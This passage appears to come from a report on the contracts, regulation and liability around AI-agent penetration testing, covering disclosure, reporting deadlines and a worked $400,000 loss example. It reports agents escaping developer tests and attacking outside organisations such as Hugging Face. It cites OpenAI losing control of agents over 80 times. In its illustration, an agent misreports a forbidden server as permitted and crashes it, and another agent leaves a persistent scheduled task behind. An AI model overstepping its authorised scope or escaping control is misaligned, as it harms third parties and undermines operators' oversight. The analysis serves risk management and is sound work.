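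The ledger's "fixed" label seems to lag well behind the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of totals and found a higher figure there, 629 patches. Garrity had recorded 421 on the same dashboard in September, so maintainers released about 208 fixes in those two months, not 15. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

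It is also fairer to measure repairs against the 5,087 reported flaws than against all 37,966 candidates, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 per cent, according to a copy of Anthropic's figures posted by Openwall (2026). Although the share has doubled, the number of unpatched reported flaws has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

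Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, which also counted 1,654 duplicates in its review, took them instead as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic discovered many of the duplicates only after reporting them, so maintainers received the same bugs twice, which is hardly better for them than a delay.

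The critics have a stronger case about quality. Anthropic's rate of 94.2 per cent true positives covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, and includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers would not fix. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much worse. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, of which only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose results VulnCheck counted, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting assessment.

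Other projects have had better results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, and says 80 per cent of its 120 findings are now fixed.

Defenders of the programme reply that repair takes time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can only include patched flaws, and by then maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones they knew about. Companies with paid staff can be faster. Claude Security's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code.

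### One consultancy, many clients

A consultancy with 20 clients like the insurer would hold 1,200 serious findings, many with a working exploit attached. A thief who broke into the consultancy could get these findings without testing 20 networks. The European Union's new register of exploited flaws carries a similar danger, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls it "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. The developer may also hold some of the consultancy's findings and exploits in the prompts it retains.

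The insurer's contract sets these rules for the consultancy's store:

- Each client's findings have their own storage and their own encryption key, and no search page covers several clients at once.
- The key is on a different system from the findings. Exploits are in a separate folder from the written reports, since most readers need only the reports.
- Only the consultants on the test and one reviewer can open the findings. The system records each time they do, and nobody sends findings by email.
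- The consultancy deletes an exploit as soon as the repair passes its retest, and deletes the written findings by day 72.
- The consultancy may reuse general methods and published flaws. It may not use the insurer's findings to train a model, prepare a sales presentation or attack another client's systems.

Deleting findings can make a later dispute harder to settle, because the insurer might claim that the consultancy never reported a flaw. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, which is a short code that software calculates from the details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the code, but anyone who later receives the details can recalculate the code and check whether it matches. The consultancy gives the insurer a dated list of these codes every week. If the insurer keeps the reports, either company can later show what the consultancy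 had found by the date of each list, even after the consultancy has deleted its own copies.

### A flaw in somebody else's product

The consultant looks up the flaw in the file-transfer server and finds no record of it. The server runs the vendor's latest version, and hundreds of other companies use the same product, including five of the consultancy's other clients.

The insurer wants the flaw fixed without anyone learning that its medical records were exposed. The vendor wants time, and may also want the flaw kept secret. The consultancy wants public credit, partly because credit for a recent CVE can help a firm qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. It also wants to warn five clients. The public, including the product's other users, needs a patch before criminals find the flaw with their own models.

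The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the details become public later. According to Anthropic, the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor releases one sooner. Details of a flaw found on day 19 would be published on day 109, or around day 105 if the vendor releases a patch on day 60. Both dates are long after the consultants have left, so the consultancy needs an exception to its day-72 deletion rule. The insurer may have to rely on its temporary block for three months.

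A client might argue that it paid for the finding and can keep it secret. It has a good case for secrecy about its own network, but a much weaker one for a flaw that endangers hundreds of other companies. Secrecy would not even help the insurer, because only the vendor can properly repair the product. The two companies settle the matter in the contract before the test:

1. The consultancy reports any new flaw in a third party's product to the vendor within five working days of confirming it. The insurer can comment on the report but cannot block it.
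2. The report leaves out the insurer's name, addresses and data. If the insurer wants more distance, the consultancy reports through a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which can pass on the flaw without naming the source.
3. Until a patch is available, the consultancy does not use the flaw in other clients' tests. It gives those clients only the protective advice that the vendor has approved.
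4. The consultancy publishes on the conventional schedule and receives the credit. It may publish earlier if criminals are already using the flaw, and may agree to a delay if the vendor is close to a patch.
5. If the vendor does not reply within 14 days, the consultancy asks a CSIRT to step in.

The third term is uncomfortable for the consultancy, which has to watch five clients run a server it knows is unsafe. But a detailed warning would reveal the flaw to five more organisations, any of which could leak it. The consultancy can instead press the vendor to tell all its customers to restrict the upload page at once. This protects the five clients and the vendor's other customers, and reveals much less than a detailed warning would.

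### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reports go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

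An authorised penetration test does not normally trigger this duty. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the Act's recitals on EUR-Lex, flaws found in good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The consultancy's discovery on day 19 therefore creates no 24-hour deadline for the vendor, the insurer or the consultancy.

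That changes if the consultants find traces of a real intruder. Suppose the server's records show that an outsider used the same flaw in March, and the insurer sends the vendor the evidence at 10:00 on day 24. The vendor would probably have to send its early warning by 10:00 on day 25 and its fuller notification by 10:00 on day 27. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the deadlines can run from a customer's complaint as well as from the manufacturer's own discovery. The insurer should send the evidence promptly and record the time, because the vendor may later dispute when it knew. The insurer may also have its own legal deadlines as the victim of a breach.

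The reporting duty covers products already on the market, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Most of the Act's other duties apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day (2026). They include handling flaws effectively for a support period of normally at least five years and having a coordinated disclosure policy. For the next year, the Act can require a vendor to report an attack within a day without requiring it to repair the flaw. The fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, also appear to start only in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), which found no official confirmation.

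The Act also allows anyone to report a flaw voluntarily to a CSIRT or to ENISA, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU's reporting platform opened without voluntary reporting, so a consultancy that wants help with a vendor that doesn't respond may have to contact the national CSIRT directly.

### When to pause the search

The insurer has 20 serious findings by the end of the first week, so it gives up its plan to leave most repairs until the final report. Its team starts repairs on day 8 and can fix 10 findings a week, so the 60 findings from the first three weeks will take until day 49 to fix, even if the agents find nothing else.

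If the agents keep searching, they will probably find more. At 20 serious findings a week, the backlog grows as follows:

| End of week | Found if the search continues | Unrepaired if the search continues | Unrepaired if it pauses after week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 6 | 120 | 70 | 10 |
| 7 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

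If the search lasted six weeks, the team would finish on day 91 instead of day 49. For much of that time, the consultancy would hold dozens of working exploits against the insurer.

Pausing the search leaves some flaws undiscovered, and the one that the agents would have found in week 4 might be worse than all the others. But the insurer could repair it promptly only by delaying something else. The two companies therefore pause the broad search and check only whether an intruder could still reach the 40 machines that pay out claims. The insurer repairs any flaw found there first.

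The contract sets the threshold for pausing in advance, because a consultancy that charges by the day has little reason to suggest stopping. The broad search pauses when the backlog reaches four weeks of repair work, or 40 findings, and resumes when it falls to one week's work. In the illustration, the backlog falls to that level on day 42, after the test has ended. Anthropic applies a looser version of this idea to its free scanning service. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

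During the pause, the consultants confirm open findings, retest repairs and look for shared causes. They discover that 14 of the 60 findings come from one faulty setting that the insurer had copied to 14 servers. One corrected template repairs all 14, so the team may finish earlier than the table suggests.

### Closing the engagement

The consultants' accounts expire at the end of day 42, but the test has left other things behind. The two companies work through a list and ask for evidence of each step:

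| What remains | What happens to it | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| API keys and the project for this test | The consultancy cancels the keys and closes the project | A request with an old key fails |
| The emergency account from the stop drill | The insurer deletes it | The insurer's directory no longer lists it |
| Agents, and any programs, test accounts or scheduled tasks they created | The consultancy removes everything in its running list | The insurer compares its machines with a record made before day 1 |
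| Firewall openings for the test machine | The insurer closes them | A connection from the test machine fails |
| The test machine's disk | The insurer keeps it sealed until day 72, then wipes it | A signed record with the disk's serial number |
| Client data held by the consultancy | The consultancy returns what the insurer wants and deletes the rest by the agreed dates | The storage system's deletion log and a list of backups with their expiry dates |

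The emergency account is easy to forget, and leaving it in place is dangerous because it can stop programs on any machine in the test. The comparison with the earlier record matters because the consultancy's list contains only what the agents logged. In the illustration, the comparison reveals a scheduled task on one server that restarts a scanning program every night. The task was missing from the list because the agent had created it through another program.

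Proof that data has been deleted is always weaker than proof that access has been removed, because the insurer can see that a key no longer works but cannot inspect every laptop and backup at the consultancy. A deletion log is better evidence than a signed certificate, which only repeats the promise to delete. The consultancy also lists what it is keeping and why: the masked command log for 12 months, details of the file-transfer flaw until publication, and the exploits for flaws whose repairs have not yet passed a retest.

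Ten repairs are still unfinished on day 42, when the consultancy's access ends. The insurer has paid in advance for two consultants to return on day 50 and test them. The consultants get one-day logins but no model, because they don't need one to repeat a known attack. Nine repairs pass. The tenth fails when the server restarts, so the engineer corrects it that afternoon, and the consultants delete the last exploit after a second test.

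## Assigning responsibility before and after an incident

An accident in one of these tests can involve the developer, the consultancy, the client and a cloud host. The insurer in the illustration wants to settle in writing before day 1 who does what and who pays.

| Task | Developer | Consultancy | Client | Cloud host | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Trains the model and sets its refusals and filters | Limits what the agent software can do | Approves the model | Runs the model as agreed with the developer | AI Act for the most powerful models; otherwise contract |
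| User vetting | Approves the firm | Checks its staff | Checks both | Checks the account holder | Mostly contract; DORA for EU financial firms |
| Scope | Forbids unauthorised work | Keeps the agent within the list | Authorises its own systems and gets others' consent | Sets the rules for tests on its cloud | Computer crime law and contract |
| Logs | Keeps prompts to detect misuse | Records every command | Keeps network records | May hold the prompts instead of the developer | Mostly contract; data protection law sets limits |
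| Repairs | Corrects the model | Retests | Repairs its own systems | Repairs its platform | Security laws for the client's sector; contract |
| Incident notice | Tells regulators and customers | Tells the client | Tells regulators and affected companies | Tells its customer | Law for regulators; mostly contract between companies |

Some tasks have no clear owner. If an agent interrupts an outside company's systems without exposing personal data, the law may not require anyone to tell that company. Even if three customers have told a developer that its model misreads address lists, the developer has no general duty to warn a fourth customer's client. Nobody has to find out why an agent acted as it did. If the developer withdraws the model during a test, the contract may not specify who pays for the lost days.

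The insurer assigns the first and third of these tasks to the consultancy and refuses to pay for lost days. It has no contract with the developer, so it cannot impose a duty to warn on it.

### European rules on suppliers

DORA applies to insurers as well as banks, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* confirms. Under Article 28, a financial firm remains "fully responsible" for its legal duties at all times, according to *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, part of the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the regulation. An EU-regulated insurer therefore cannot excuse itself to its supervisor by saying that the consultancy ran the agent. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts and examine each supplier before signing a contract.

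Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. Such dependence is easy to overlook with cyber-capable models. If the insurer rents its 900 cloud machines from Amazon and the consultancy also reaches the model through Amazon, a single outage could disable both the insurer's systems and the agent testing them. Hiring a second consultancy won't reduce the dependence if it uses the same model.

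Article 30 requires the parties to set out their rights and duties in one written contract. Hannes Snellman lists the required terms, which include the countries where the supplier will process data, notice before those locations change, and termination rights. The supplier must also help with an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. For services that support a critical or important function, the firm also needs audit rights, tested contingency plans and a transition period to move to another supplier.

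All this may not apply to a 42-day test, because DORA defines technology services as those a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A consultancy that monitors a client's network all year clearly fits the definition, but one that visits once may not. The insurer uses Article 30 as its checklist anyway, since its supervisor may interpret the definition more broadly.

European supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of suppliers that matter to the whole financial sector. According to The Stack, the 19 companies include Accenture, Capgemini and IBM, all Daybreak partners, and the cloud hosts Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, so supervisors had less power over them than over the companies that deliver their models.

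NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It also covers cloud hosts and managed security providers, whose services can include penetration testing, according to its recitals. A consultancy can therefore have its own duties under NIS2 even if its client has none. A covered consultancy must manage its security risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents. Its directors must approve its risk-management measures and may be personally liable for failures. The details vary because each member state writes the directive into its own law.

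Suppliers sometimes use NIS2 to resist DORA's contract terms. In a case where a provider questioned those terms because it was already subject to NIS2, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, answered that DORA takes precedence for financial firms and that they can't delegate their duties under it. A NIS2 certificate from a consultancy is therefore not an adequate substitute for giving the insurer audit rights.

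### The AI Act and its research exemption

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A consultancy that only uses a model does not have these duties. The duties also do little for an injured client, because any fine goes to public funds.

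The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release. The agents that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers those tests. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the law needed an update. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reads the exemption narrowly and argues that the Act may apply once a company puts a system to use internally, even if no outsider can buy it.

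The AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition. Under Recital 25, available in the online AI Act Explorer, research must still comply with other EU law, so developers may be held responsible under other rules even if the exemption applies.

Consultancies and their clients can mostly ignore this dispute, because the model they use is already on the market and testing a client's network is using the model, not researching it.

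### American rules and the reporting deadlines

No general federal law assigns liability when an AI agent causes damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue an intruder for losses, including revenue lost while a service was down. The victim must normally show losses of at least $5,000 and that somebody accessed the computer intentionally, which is hard to prove if an agent went beyond its authorized systems while its operator was away. The Act also does not allow claims for negligent software design, so it is of little use against a developer.

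State law fills part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent only halted a company's computers for a day would probably not qualify. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identified the same weakness after the summer's incidents. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

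The main reporting rules differ in whom they bind and in how much force they have:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it and at most 24 hours after learning of it | Binding |
| NIS2 | Organisations in the listed sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Binding through national law |
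| AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Without undue delay | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
| New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms | Insurers and banks licensed there | 72 hours | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding |
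| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Nobody | None | Guidance |

Guidance can become binding if a contract refers to it. A consultancy's promise to "follow the NIST framework" is enforceable but vague, so the insurer prefers a list of specific actions.

### The lawsuit and the investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed warning signs for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more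 than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

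Other states have taken earlier steps. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which is a demand for information and not a finding of fault.

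The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

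Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to an anonymously sourced Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, but the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

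All these cases concern developers' own tests, so they will not settle what happens when a consultancy's agent leaves its scope. Consultancies should still worry about the word "foreseeable", because after the summer's disclosures, a firm that runs an agent without a firewall would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have expected trouble.

### What the contract has to add

The developers' published rules protect the developers first. OpenAI makes the user responsible for staying within the approved scope, and its policy on cyber abuse also forbids work that exceeds the permission given. If an agent strays outside that scope, the consultancy can therefore lose its OpenAI access as well as money. For breaches of retained data, Anthropic refers customers to their own agreements. The client needs more protection than these rules provide, and most of it has to come from the consultancy.

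| Subject | What the developers publish | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI: the user is responsible | The consultancy answers for its agents as it does for its staff |
| Continued access | OpenAI: a contract or purchase does not guarantee access | A backup model and no charge for lost days |
| Breach notice | Anthropic: each customer's agreement decides | A deadline in hours that applies to every supplier |
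| Compensation | Neither developer's access rules promise any to a client | An indemnity with insurance behind it |

A liability cap is the most that one company can recover from the other under the contract. Caps keep consultancies in business, since one mistake in a bank's network could cost far more than the fee. But the cap should not apply to every claim. The insurer asks for exceptions, or a much higher cap, for work outside the scope, leaks of client data and deliberate misconduct.

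An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually when an outsider makes a claim. Testers often ask the client to indemnify them. This is reasonable for machines on the scope list, because only the client can know what it owns. The clause becomes dangerous if it covers every claim "arising from the services", because the client could then have to pay claims caused by the tester's agent attacking a machine the client had expressly excluded.

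A generous indemnity is worth little if neither the consultancy nor its insurer can be made to pay. Many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder has only because it agreed to them in a contract, which may include an unlimited indemnity. Some exclude unauthorised access to computers, which is a fair description of what an agent does when it goes outside its scope. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data firm, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The client should read the policy's exclusions, because a certificate of insurance normally shows only the amount and the dates.

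Audit rights can conflict with the developer's terms. Where DORA's stricter list applies, the client's right to inspect must be "not impeded or limited by other contractual arrangements". A consultancy that has also accepted Anthropic's rule against showing customers raw output might have to break one of those commitments if the client asks for an agent's transcript. DORA allows the parties to agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, but protecting a developer's secrets is a different reason. The consultancy should raise this conflict with Anthropic before it signs.

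If the cloud host has 72 hours to tell the developer about a breach, the developer has 72 hours to tell the consultancy, and the consultancy has 24 hours to tell the client, the client may not learn of the breach for a week even if everyone meets their deadline. The insurer can require the consultancy to pass on any warning within four hours and to choose the hosting arrangement with the shorter chain of notice, but it cannot change the first two contracts.

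The duty to preserve evidence has to cover the developer and the host too. The contract should let the insurer stop all deletion with a single written notice, which the consultancy forwards to both on the same day. The developer may not be obliged to comply with a private company's request, so the consultancy should also export any records it is allowed to keep.

The same reasoning applies to subcontractors. The developer and the host are in effect suppliers to the consultancy, and the client would like the consultancy to be responsible for both. Few consultancies will accept this for a developer whose terms they can't negotiate. The insurer settles for a narrower promise. The consultancy is fully responsible for any person or firm that operates the agent, but for the developer and the host, it is responsible only for choosing them carefully and passing on any compensation it obtains.

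### Firms that test, repair and audit

A consultancy that finds flaws can usually offer to repair them, and because it already knows the systems, it could start the next day. But it earns more if the findings look numerous and severe, and if it retests its own repairs, it has a reason to pass them. A model adds to the temptation because it can produce hundreds of findings in a few weeks. The client can keep the advantages and reduce the conflict of interest by setting the severity ratings itself, pricing the repairs separately and having someone else retest them.

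Under the DORA recitals, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, a financial firm should assess potential conflicts of interest before signing a contract. One new conflict is that the consultancy depends on the model's developer for access, so it may prefer not to blame the model after an accident. It may also prefer not to blame its own staff, and so may blame the client's firewall instead. The insurer therefore reserves the right to choose the investigator.

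The rules are stricter if the tester also audits the client's accounts. EY, KPMG and PwC, all Daybreak partners, belong to the small group of firms that audit most large companies. To prevent auditors from checking their own work, American securities rules bar a listed company's auditor from designing or implementing systems that produce the company's financial information, or making management decisions for it. The company's audit committee must approve permitted services in advance.

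EU law has similar bans for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. After an auditor has provided other permitted services for three consecutive years, the law also caps its fees for them at 70 per cent of its average audit fee over those years. An auditor that averages €1 million a year for the audit could charge at most €700,000 for all other services, and a large penetration test would use up much of that.

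Neither set of rules bans penetration tests by name. The insurer's auditor could perhaps test the 40 machines that pay out claims, if the audit committee agreed. Redesigning the controls on those machines afterwards would be much harder to justify, because the payments go into the accounts that the auditor audits. The simplest solution is to hire another firm, which the insurer does.

### A loss of $400,000

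On day 33 in the illustration, an agent is looking for a route to the machines that pay claims. That morning, an engineer at the insurer changed a firewall rule for a supplier that had consented to the test, and typed too wide a range of addresses. The range includes a server belonging to one of the three suppliers that never replied. The agent describes the server as permitted, a consultant approves the exploit without checking the list, and the server crashes. The two companies stop the agent in four minutes, but the supplier needs eight hours to restore its system and loses $50,000 an hour, or $400,000 in total.

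The supplier's own insurance pays nothing, because it covers lost business only after eight hours. The supplier claims the money from its customer, the insurer, under their supply contract, which makes the insurer responsible for anyone it lets into the shared network. The insurer pays, then seeks reimbursement from the consultancy.

Two versions of the testing contract both make the consultancy responsible for work outside the scope, but they lead to different results because the first caps its liability at $250,000 for everything and the second sets no cap for work outside the scope. In each case, the consultancy has an insurance policy that covers agents, but it must pay the first $50,000 of a claim itself (the excess).

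| Who bears the loss | With the $250,000 cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | $0 | $0 |
| The insurer | $150,000 | $0 |
| The consultancy | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The consultancy's insurance policy | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| The developer | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The cap covers the first five hours, and the insurer pays for the other three. The consultancy itself pays the same amount under both contracts, so it should be willing to give up the cap if the premium for the larger cover is modest.

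The consultancy will point out that the insurer's engineer opened the firewall. Suppose an arbitrator finds the insurer 25 per cent at fault. Without the cap, the insurer would bear $100,000 of the $400,000 loss and the consultancy would pay the other $300,000. With the cap, the consultancy pays $250,000 whether or not the insurer is found 25 per cent at fault. The insurer's share of the blame would have to exceed 37.5 per cent to reduce that payment.

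If the consultancy's policy excludes AI agents and the consultancy is a small firm with only $120,000, the insurer is left with $280,000 of the loss under either contract. The consultancy owes $250,000 under one and $400,000 under the other, but it can pay only $120,000. The insurer should therefore check the consultancy's insurance before arguing about the cap.

The supplier could also sue the consultancy directly. Because the supplier never signed the testing contract, the cap does not normally limit its claim. However, courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for carelessness that caused only financial loss, so the supplier first claims against the company it has a contract with.

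The developer's routine records from day 33 will be deleted around day 63, so the insurer sends its preservation notice on the evening of the crash, and the consultancy forwards it immediately.

### Should the developer pay more?

The developer pays nothing in either version, although its model described a forbidden server as permitted. The best argument for making the developer bear part of the loss is that nobody else can correct the model. Forrester describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. A developer also sees the same mistake across many customers, long before any one consultancy could recognise a pattern. Sharing the loss would give it a financial reason to look for such patterns and warn people.

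The developer also chooses to sell a model with reduced refusals and profits from it. A carmaker can't avoid all responsibility for its brakes by telling drivers to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive places some responsibility on developers by treating software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover property used solely for work, so the supplier in the illustration gets nothing from it.

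On the other hand, the developer knew neither the scope nor the firewall rule, and it could not take back the command. A consultant and an engineer could each have prevented the crash by checking a list. If the developer paid for their mistakes, both companies would have less reason to check. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions and software around it, as OpenAI's repeated evaluation showed. In a client's network, the consultancy often provides both.

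Developers would also pass on the cost. Suppose one test in 500 causes a loss of $400,000. Full liability would then add an average of $800 to the price of each test, which any client could afford. If one test in 10,000 also caused a loss of $500 million, that would add another $50,000. A developer facing such a bill might approve only the largest consultancies, and smaller clients would turn to firms that use open-weight models, whose makers often can't be found or made to pay.

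These objections are good reasons not to make the developer liable for everything, but it should still be liable for what it alone controls. It should pay if thieves reach the model through its systems, if it switches off a safeguard it had promised to keep, or if it conceals a dangerous fault it knows about. In the illustration, the developer would owe nothing if this was the first time the model had misread a list of addresses. If three other consultancies had reported the same fault in the previous month and the developer had told nobody, it should bear a substantial part of the $400,000. A legal duty to warn would be a small burden on developers, since they already know which organisations they have approved and how to reach them.
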